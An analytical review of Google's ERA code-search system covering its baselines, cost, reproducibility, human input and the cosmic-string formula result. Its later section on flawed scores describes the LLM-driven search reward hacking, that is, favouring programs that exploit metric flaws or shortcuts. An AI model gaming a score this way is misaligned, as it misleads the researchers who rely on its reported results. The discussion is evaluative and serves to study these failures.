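On the single-cell task, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between ERA and best-of-N. Best-of-N scores ranged from 0.6129 with Mistral Medium to 0.6740 with GPT-5, a spread of 0.061, while the largest gain from the search was 0.025. GPT-5 with best-of-N had the highest score of any model and method compared.

ERA's search narrowed the spread between models from 0.061 to 0.034, because the weaker models gained more. Gemini 2.5 Flash with ERA scored higher than the newer and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro with best-of-N, but only nearly matched it on flu. A laboratory could use a search to get better results from a cheap model, although the saving depends on prices and on how many programs each approach needs.

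Aygün and colleagues consider the GPT-5 result unimportant because the model's first answers were already good enough on this problem. They expect improving models to saturate tasks that were once difficult, and recommend tree search for problems that are still hard. The flu results partly support this view, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they call state of the art at publication, gained more from the search than any other model. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little, so the results from five models on two tasks don't show a simple trend.

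The ERA team also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main experiments, but found that its modest improvements over Gemini 2.5 Flash were not worth the extra cost.

### Does the rule for choosing programs matter?

Unlike ERA, best-of-N never shows the model an earlier program and has no rule for choosing between programs until the end. ERA's lead could therefore come mainly from rewriting earlier programs, with the formula for choosing which one to rewrite contributing little.

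Referee 7 suggested comparing ERA with what most programmers do, which is to ask for a solution and then keep asking for improvements. The referee thought the existing search trees might show what would have happened if ERA had always rewritten the newest program, or always the best one. The ERA team replied that best-of-N was the more useful comparison. Elsewhere in their replies, they say ERA also beat "greedy algorithms" on Kaggle, but they published no figures for this.

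The search trees are now public, so an outsider could try part of the analysis by tracing each winning program's ancestors and counting how often the search picked a parent that was not the best program at the time. If this almost never happened, a rule that always rewrites the best program might have done as well. If several key steps started from lower-ranked programs, ERA's ability to go back to them was probably important.

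The ERA team also compared ERA internally at Google with AlphaEvolve, which uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of tree search, and found their performance "largely similar". This suggests that the exact search method matters less than the cycle of rewriting and grading, although the details of this comparison are unpublished too.

### Simple baselines in other studies

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this idea on other systems by comparing purpose-built code-writing systems with two very simple alternatives. The first was plain sampling, the same as best-of-N. The second was *sequential conditioned sampling*, in which the model writes a batch of programs, then receives a random selection of those that ran successfully and writes the next batch. The model can build on earlier work, but the selection doesn't favour programs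 with high scores.

The rivals were AIDE and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The two sides had the same limit on money, programs or time.

| Task | Limit | Rival | Plain sampling equal or better | Sequential sampling equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
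| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the mathematical problems, each simple method's successes included two ties with ShinkaEvolve. Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so these counts could change if the runs were repeated.

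The Kaggle results are the most relevant to ERA, because most of its tasks also involve training a model on data. Plain sampling lost to AIDE in eight of ten competitions, while sequential sampling did about as well as AIDE. Showing the model earlier programs clearly helped, but AIDE, which has a more elaborate way of choosing them, had no clear advantage. ERA's win over AIDE on its own Kaggle benchmark does not contradict this, since Gideoni and colleagues did not test ERA. But because sequential sampling roughly matched AIDE, beating AIDE is weaker evidence for a search rule than it first appears. Running ERA with a randomly chosen parent at each step would show what its rule adds.

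Gideoni and colleagues also found that noisy scores can make a search look better than it is. In one experiment, the systems designed *scaffolds*, programs that make a series of calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches picked scaffolds partly because of lucky scores, and the winners scored lower when the researchers evaluated them again. After ten evaluations each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from plain sampling showed no clear difference. A simple scaffold designed by a person, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, did better than both on the test questions. This is a good reason to be careful with comparisons based only on validation scores.

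Other work gives more support to iterative search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested it on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between groups of users. The paper compared prompting alone with an evolutionary search that wrote 16 initial programs and then made 12 rounds of four rewrites. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals and used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The evolutionary search kept improving as it used more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. ERA had a similar advantage over best-of-N with Gemini 2.5 Flash, another small model.

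These results are compatible. Rewriting earlier programs often beats starting again, especially in tasks that need many small improvements, but plain sampling can do just as well when the model can write a strong solution in one attempt. Evidence that an elaborate search rule beats a simple one is much harder to find, and many studies leave out the simple methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, compares its system with the open-source systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve at equal budgets. It uses published scores for AlphaEvolve because Google has not released the code.

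### What people supplied

People chose the six tasks. The criteria in an early version of the paper included slow recent progress in the field, scientific relevance and usefulness to at least one of the researchers. People also prepared the data and the scoring code, selected and filtered the research ideas, wrote the hints and decided which search to run next.

Aygün and colleagues report that such help substantially improved performance on the Kaggle benchmark. One version of the prompt included standard advice for winning competitions, such as combining several models and checking the data for leaks. Another included instructions for the model to write its own gradient-boosting library instead of calling an existing one.

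Gideoni and colleagues measured a similar effect in ShinkaEvolve on the task of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The system reached its best known result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

How people set up the problem can matter even more. In another of the mathematical tasks, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

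ERA didn't always need hints. It also beat ComBat on the single-cell task with no research idea in the prompt, though that run still depended on scoring code and data that people had prepared.

Referee 5 also asked for a version of best-of-N with the same human advice in its prompt, to separate the effect of the hints from that of the search. The ERA team replied that they had made such comparisons on Kaggle, using summaries of the best human solutions, and that tree search was significantly better, but they did not publish the numbers. The ablation and tuning checks on the single-cell task don't measure the search's contribution, because they examine only the finished program and its published rivals.

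### Can outsiders reproduce the results?

When *Nature*'s referees first reviewed the paper, they found programs that ERA had written but no code for ERA itself. Referee 1 considered this inconsistent with the journal's code-sharing rules. Referee 4 added that the published programs did not run as provided. Referee 7 was less worried because the pseudocode was clear enough for someone to rebuild the search.

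In February 2026 the ERA team supplied a reference version of the search and wrote that it "enables replication of the paper results". That claim was too strong, because a reader could connect the code to a language model and a grading program but would still have to recreate much of the rest of the experimental setup. Referee 1 found that the code imported software that was not publicly available and lacked instructions and examples. Referee 6, who gave the most detailed list of missing parts, asked the team to release the full system or explain which components they had to withhold.

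Referee 4 had more success and ran the basic example after changing one line that set where the program saved its output. The referee still thought commercial language models posed a general problem, because nobody can repeat an experiment without all the prompts and settings.

In a brief April reply to Referee 1, the team pointed out that it had submitted code and examples in a Code Ocean capsule, a package that runs in an online computing environment. In the same letter, the team promised to move this code to a public repository but did not answer Referee 6's request.

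On publication day, the Google Research repository contained the tree search, a complete example for one Kaggle competition on Californian house prices, and notebooks for two scientific tasks. Users need access to a Gemini model to run the example. A separate website holds the best programs for all six tasks and the full search tree from one representative run of each.

Because the model's answers vary, even a search with all the original prompts and settings would produce different programs. A fair replication would therefore run several new searches and check whether their scores are similar.

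No outside group appears to have published such a replication for any of the scientific tasks. Dorfman and Brenner describe further projects that Google's scientists and their collaborators carried out with ERA. These projects can show that the system is useful elsewhere, but they don't provide an independent estimate of how often a new search would match the published scores.

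## What do these tasks share that suits them to score-driven code search?

In all five tasks, a computer can grade programs automatically, a bad program does no harm, and the language model has already learned relevant methods in training. ERA has also produced new results outside these benchmarks, but only after people had written a score for each problem. The main danger is a score that differs slightly from what people want, because a search of 500 programs is likely to find one that scores well only because of that difference.

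### Seven shared properties

ERA's search needs a task that can be scored automatically. It runs hundreds of trials, so each trial must take little time and compute, and a failed one must do no harm. Rewriting a good program only works better than starting again if slightly better programs get slightly better scores. The model must also know something about the problem and be able to fit its answer into one reply. The search can run without fresh data, but people need fresh data to check whether the best program's score holds up.

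| Property | Single-cell data | Zebrafish brain | Satellite images | Time series | Integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | Yes, with some faulty metrics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial progress shows | Yes | Yes, in tiny steps | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap trials | Yes | Barely | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
| Fresh data for a final check | Yes, six other datasets | Yes, from the same fish | Unclear | Yes, from the same series | Yes, but only 19 cases |
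| Published methods to borrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One short program, familiar libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Partial progress is easiest to see when the score averages many parts. Raising one of the 13 single-cell metrics by 0.13 raises their average by 0.01, which is enough to move a program up the ranking. The satellite score averages 17 classes, and the zebrafish error averages 71,721 neurons over 32 time steps. With a pass-or-fail score, all failing programs would tie, and the search would have little to guide it until one passed.

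The integrals come closest to that situation. Their score uses a logarithm, so it improves when the error falls from 1,000 times the true value to the size of the true value, although both answers are useless. Progress still came in jumps separated by long flat stretches.

The winning programs all relied on methods already in the literature. They combined ComBat with BBKNN, standard image networks with pretrained encoders, or `quad()` with Euler's transformation. These tasks suited ERA partly because they needed a good combination or adjustment of known parts. The results are much weaker evidence of how ERA would perform on problems that need an unpublished idea.

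The programs were also short. According to Aygün and colleagues, the model's replies averaged from about 3,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the satellite images to 9,300 for the time series. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is a few hundred lines of code, so the model could rewrite the whole program each time. A full weather model is far too long to rewrite in full each time, although a search could still rewrite one formula inside it.

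Failed trials in these tasks are harmless. A crash in the sandbox wastes a few minutes, whereas a failed chemistry experiment uses up materials and a failed drug trial can injure people. The winning program may still cause harm when people use it later, and Aygün and colleagues warn that ERA lowers the expertise someone needs to deploy advanced models in sensitive or dangerous fields.

Every task in the table had an automatic score, but the table contains only successes, so it can't show which properties are necessary. The ERA team also wrote in the *Peer Review File* that it focused on tasks "directly graded against humans", which favours fields with a clear score and existing programs to beat. Still, ERA did well on the zebrafish task despite slow trials and on the integrals despite uneven progress, so a task can be weak on either trial speed or steady progress and still be suitable.

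### What a search costs

Aygün and colleagues publish the average machine time per program for each task. The machine hours in the last column are for a search of 500 programs, regardless of the size of the actual searches.

| Task | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens in the reply | Minutes to run | Processor | Machine hours for 500 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals | 224,415 | 6,074 | 1.5 | CPU | 12.5 |
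| Single-cell data | 16,171 | 4,183 | 8.0 | GPU | 67 |
| Satellite images | 7,186 | 3,172 | 16.4 | GPU | 137 |
| Time series (GIFT-Eval) | 15,828 | 9,308 | 53.3 | CPU | 444 |
| Zebrafish brain (ZAPBench) | 16,809 | 8,036 | 192.2 | GPU | 1,602 |

(Images in the prompt inflate the first number for the integrals.)

A 500-program search on the single-cell task therefore used about 8.1 million prompt tokens and 2.1 million reply tokens, or 10.2 million in total. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the language model would cost about $10. Running the programs took a combined total of about 67 hours on T4 graphics processors. The whole search lasted about seven hours, so nine or ten programs must have been running at once on average.

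The full single-cell experiment took at least 109 searches, with 33 for the 11 base programs and at least one for each of the other 76 programs. That many searches would use about 1.1 billion tokens and 7,300 GPU hours. A university laboratory could easily afford one search, but probably not the whole experiment.

For most of these tasks, scoring a program takes much longer than writing it, so a faster language model would hardly shorten the search. At 100 tokens per second, the model would write a single-cell program in about 42 seconds, which then takes eight minutes to run.

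More machines would speed up the search only up to a point, because good choices about what to try next depend on the results of earlier programs. With ten programs running at a time, 500 zebrafish programs take 50 rounds of 3.2 hours, or nearly a week. If each trial took a month, as some laboratory experiments do, the same 50 rounds would take more than four years.

### Prediction or discovery?

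In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 1 objects that five of the paper's six tasks are predictive modelling. The referee sees ERA's results as engineering and optimisation rather than science in the strict sense, which means reasoning about theories, mechanisms and mathematics. The count is slightly too high, since batch integration corrects data rather than predicting anything, but the objection still holds because that task also consists of improving a program's score on a benchmark.

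The ERA team agreed that the benchmarks are mainly prediction and optimisation, but replied that the same search had since made discoveries. It cited an exact formula for the radiation from cosmic strings, the circuit of the simulated zebrafish, and a then-unpublished analysis of how air traffic affects the sunlight the Earth reflects. The zebrafish circuit is weaker support than the team suggests, because people had given the model much of the circuit's structure.

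Referee 1 wrote that preprints were not enough to support such broad claims. The team then replaced "superhuman" with "expert-level", and "general problem-solving capability" with "general capability for empirical software optimization". The new wording fits the six benchmarks well. The case for a broader capability depends mainly on the cosmic string work.

### The cosmic-string formula

Cosmic strings are hypothetical, extremely thin defects that may have formed in the early universe. A loop of string would vibrate and give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, numbered N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For one well-studied type of loop, the power at each frequency depends on an integral over all directions in space:

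I(N, α) = ∫ f(e₁) · f(e₂) dΩ, where f(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

The angle α describes the shape of the loop, and e₁ and e₂ are the cosines of the angles between the wave direction and two fixed lines. The numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero when t is 1 or −1, which makes the integral awkward for a computer and for the usual algebraic methods.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes the integral as a roadblock in theoretical astrophysics and says it had been solved only for odd N or, approximately, for large N. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a physicist used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to solve part of the problem and called the general case, with any α, the obvious next step. So people had already chosen the question and judged it worth answering.

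Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) found the general solution in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* by combining ERA's tree search with Gemini Deep Think, a model designed for long chains of reasoning. For each formula it proposed, the model also wrote a Python function to compute its value. The score was the difference between this value and an accurate numerical estimate of the integral, at randomly chosen N and α.

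The search tried about 600 candidates and discarded more than 80% of them for algebraic mistakes or numerical failures. The model received error messages as well as the score, which helped because one wrong step can put a formula far off even when the rest is right. Once the search had a valid solution, the researchers described it in the prompt under the instruction "Do NOT Use this Method". They obtained six different methods by repeating this.

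The best method writes f as a sum of *Gegenbauer polynomials*, a standard family of functions. The integrals that give the size of each term contain a factor of 1 − t², which cancels the troublesome denominator. Three of the other methods use ordinary powers of t and become unreliable as N grows, and one of them fails completely at N = 20. At that point, their sums contain terms of around 10²⁶ that nearly cancel, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

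This problem has most of the properties in the first table, including trials that take little compute, known mathematics and short programs. New values of N and α also provide an unlimited supply of tests. However, the score does not match the goal. The researchers wanted a formula, but the score measured only whether a function returned the right number, so a program that computed the integral numerically would have scored very well. They had to ask for an elegant closed form in the prompt, and one version also ruled out numerical integration.

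The score also couldn't measure whether the written derivation was correct. The formula for one of the six methods was missing a factor, and the search missed the error. A more advanced version of Deep Think found it later, when a researcher started a new session and asked it to verify the results. In the same session, the model turned the best method's infinite sum into a finite expression. Brenner and colleagues call this step a "human-AI handoff rather than a fully autonomous pipeline", although their abstract says the AI solved the problem autonomously.

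People also guided the work on large N. They asked Deep Think for an approximation, compared it with numerical results, saw that it needed another term and asked for that too. They then asked whether the resulting series could be simplified. The answer was

P ≈ 128Gμ² / (π²N² sin²α) · [γ + ln(Nπ sin α) + cos α · ln tan(α/2)]

where P is the power at frequency N, G is the gravitational constant, μ is the string's mass per unit length and γ is about 0.577. For a square loop, α is 90° and the bracket reduces to γ + ln(Nπ), or about 6.33 when N is 100.

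Aygün and colleagues credit the search with both the six methods and this approximation. Brenner and colleagues give a more detailed account, in which the approximation came from the later conversation with Deep Think, which had no automatic score to improve.

The cosmic-string work partly supports the ERA team's reply to Referee 1. The search found exact solutions to an open problem, which goes beyond predictive modelling. But people chose the problem, invented the score, noticed what the score left out and asked the questions that led to the simplest result. Brenner and colleagues say they don't claim the problem has deep significance for theoretical physics.

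### How a search exploits a flawed score

A flaw in a score matters more when a search makes hundreds of attempts. Suppose one rewrite in 200 happens to raise the score through a flaw. Someone who tries ten versions by hand has about a 5% chance of producing such a rewrite. A search that tries 500 has a 92% chance, and it then favours that program and its descendants, even if the language model produced the rewrite by accident.

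A program can score well on some of these benchmarks and still be flawed. Some integration metrics can give a perfect score to badly mixed batches. The single-cell score did not penalise programs that would run out of memory on full-size data. In the simulated-fish study, the search without a wiring diagram found a shortcut that failed on a new stimulus.

Noise in a score can have a similar effect, as Gideoni and colleagues found when ShinkaEvolve picked programs that had scored well by luck. Repeated testing reveals lucky scores but not errors that the metric makes every time.

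When Referee 5 raised the risk of reward hacking, the ERA team mainly answered that people must read the code. The team said that people had done so for the paper's examples, and that reading it takes far less time than inventing the methods would have.

Reading the code works well when the cheating is visible in it. For example, a call to a numerical integrator in a cosmic-string program shows that the program contains no formula. But a program that merely benefits from a bad metric, as can happen with single-cell data, has to be tested with a different kind of score.

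The team told Referee 3 that it had added a section on limitations, including the risk of reward hacking when a score doesn't match the goal. The published discussion has a paragraph on safety but doesn't mention reward hacking. The closest passage is in the supplement, where Aygün and colleagues explain that designing a score is iterative. In practice, a user would run a search, find out what is wrong with the winning program, change the score and search again. For the single-cell task, each round would take another 67 GPU hours.

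### Which properties do Google's later projects keep?

Google has since used ERA for carbon dioxide maps, river forecasts, solar panels and retail sales. A computer can score the outcomes of all four projects, but new data are harder to get than for the benchmarks.

The carbon dioxide project uses weather satellite images to estimate how much of the gas is in the air. Google Research (2026) trained the model on measurements from two more precise instruments, OCO-2 and OCO-3, then compared its estimates with OCO-2 data from other years and with a network of ground stations. This is a good independent check, but it covers very little of the map. OCO-2 returns to a given place every 16 days, while the model can produce an estimate every ten minutes, or up to 2,304 between visits, so most estimates have no direct measurement to confirm them.

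Forecasts of river flow and retail sales are limited instead by how slowly outcomes arrive. *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Sierra Nevada Watersheds with Agentic AI* (2026) uses California's public records of river flow and the state's own forecasts. A seasonal forecast has only one outcome per river each year, and neighbouring rivers tend to have wet and dry years together. Monthly retail figures give twelve outcomes a year. Dorfman and Brenner report that ERA's retail model matched or beat a commercial consensus forecast and one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. With so few outcomes, it takes years to tell whether a small lead is due to luck.

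*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) used ERA to search for three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy. In one experiment, ERA could use up to 50 panels with a total area up to 20 times the ground they covered. The best design looked like a tilted waffle, with partitions leaning exactly 19° to the south. In Boston, the location used for the design, the midsummer sun is 19° from vertical at noon, so the partitions would be edge-on to it and cast almost no shadow.

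This close match suggests the score measured energy on a day near midsummer. At noon in midwinter, the sun over Boston is about 66° from vertical, so the same partitions would cast long shadows. Someone who wanted power all year would need a score that covered all seasons, and the search would probably return a different shape.

The waffle also collected less energy than an earlier 20-panel design with a quarter of the permitted area. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* suggests that this may be due to a physical limit on how well panels can avoid shading each other. A simpler explanation is that the search stopped too early. Unless the rules required all 50 panels, the 20-panel design was also allowed under the looser limits, so the best possible design would have collected at least as much energy.

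### Research without an automatic score

Without an automatic score, people have to grade the attempts. If an expert needed half an hour for each, 500 attempts would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. The expert would also have to apply the same standard throughout, because the search depends on comparing attempts.

Choosing a question is an example of such work. In its reply to Referee 1, the ERA team wrote that a large part of scientific reasoning is "getting to the question", and that ERA can assist with this but doesn't cover all of it. Google offers separate tools for other parts of research, including one built with AI co-scientist that generates hypotheses. On the single-cell task, only one of AI co-scientist's twelve ideas led to a program that beat the leaderboard. The benchmark made it possible to test these ideas in hours, but most hypotheses in biology would need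 a laboratory experiment.

People also did a lot of unscored work for the ERA paper. They checked the 38 integrals by hand and decided which rival methods to include. These decisions led to some of the paper's weakest parts, such as the missing comparison with routines designed for oscillating integrals. ERA could lower the error of its single forecasting library from 0.82 to 0.734, but the search could not determine whether a leaderboard from May 2025 was still a fair comparison a year later, a problem that Referee 1 had to raise.
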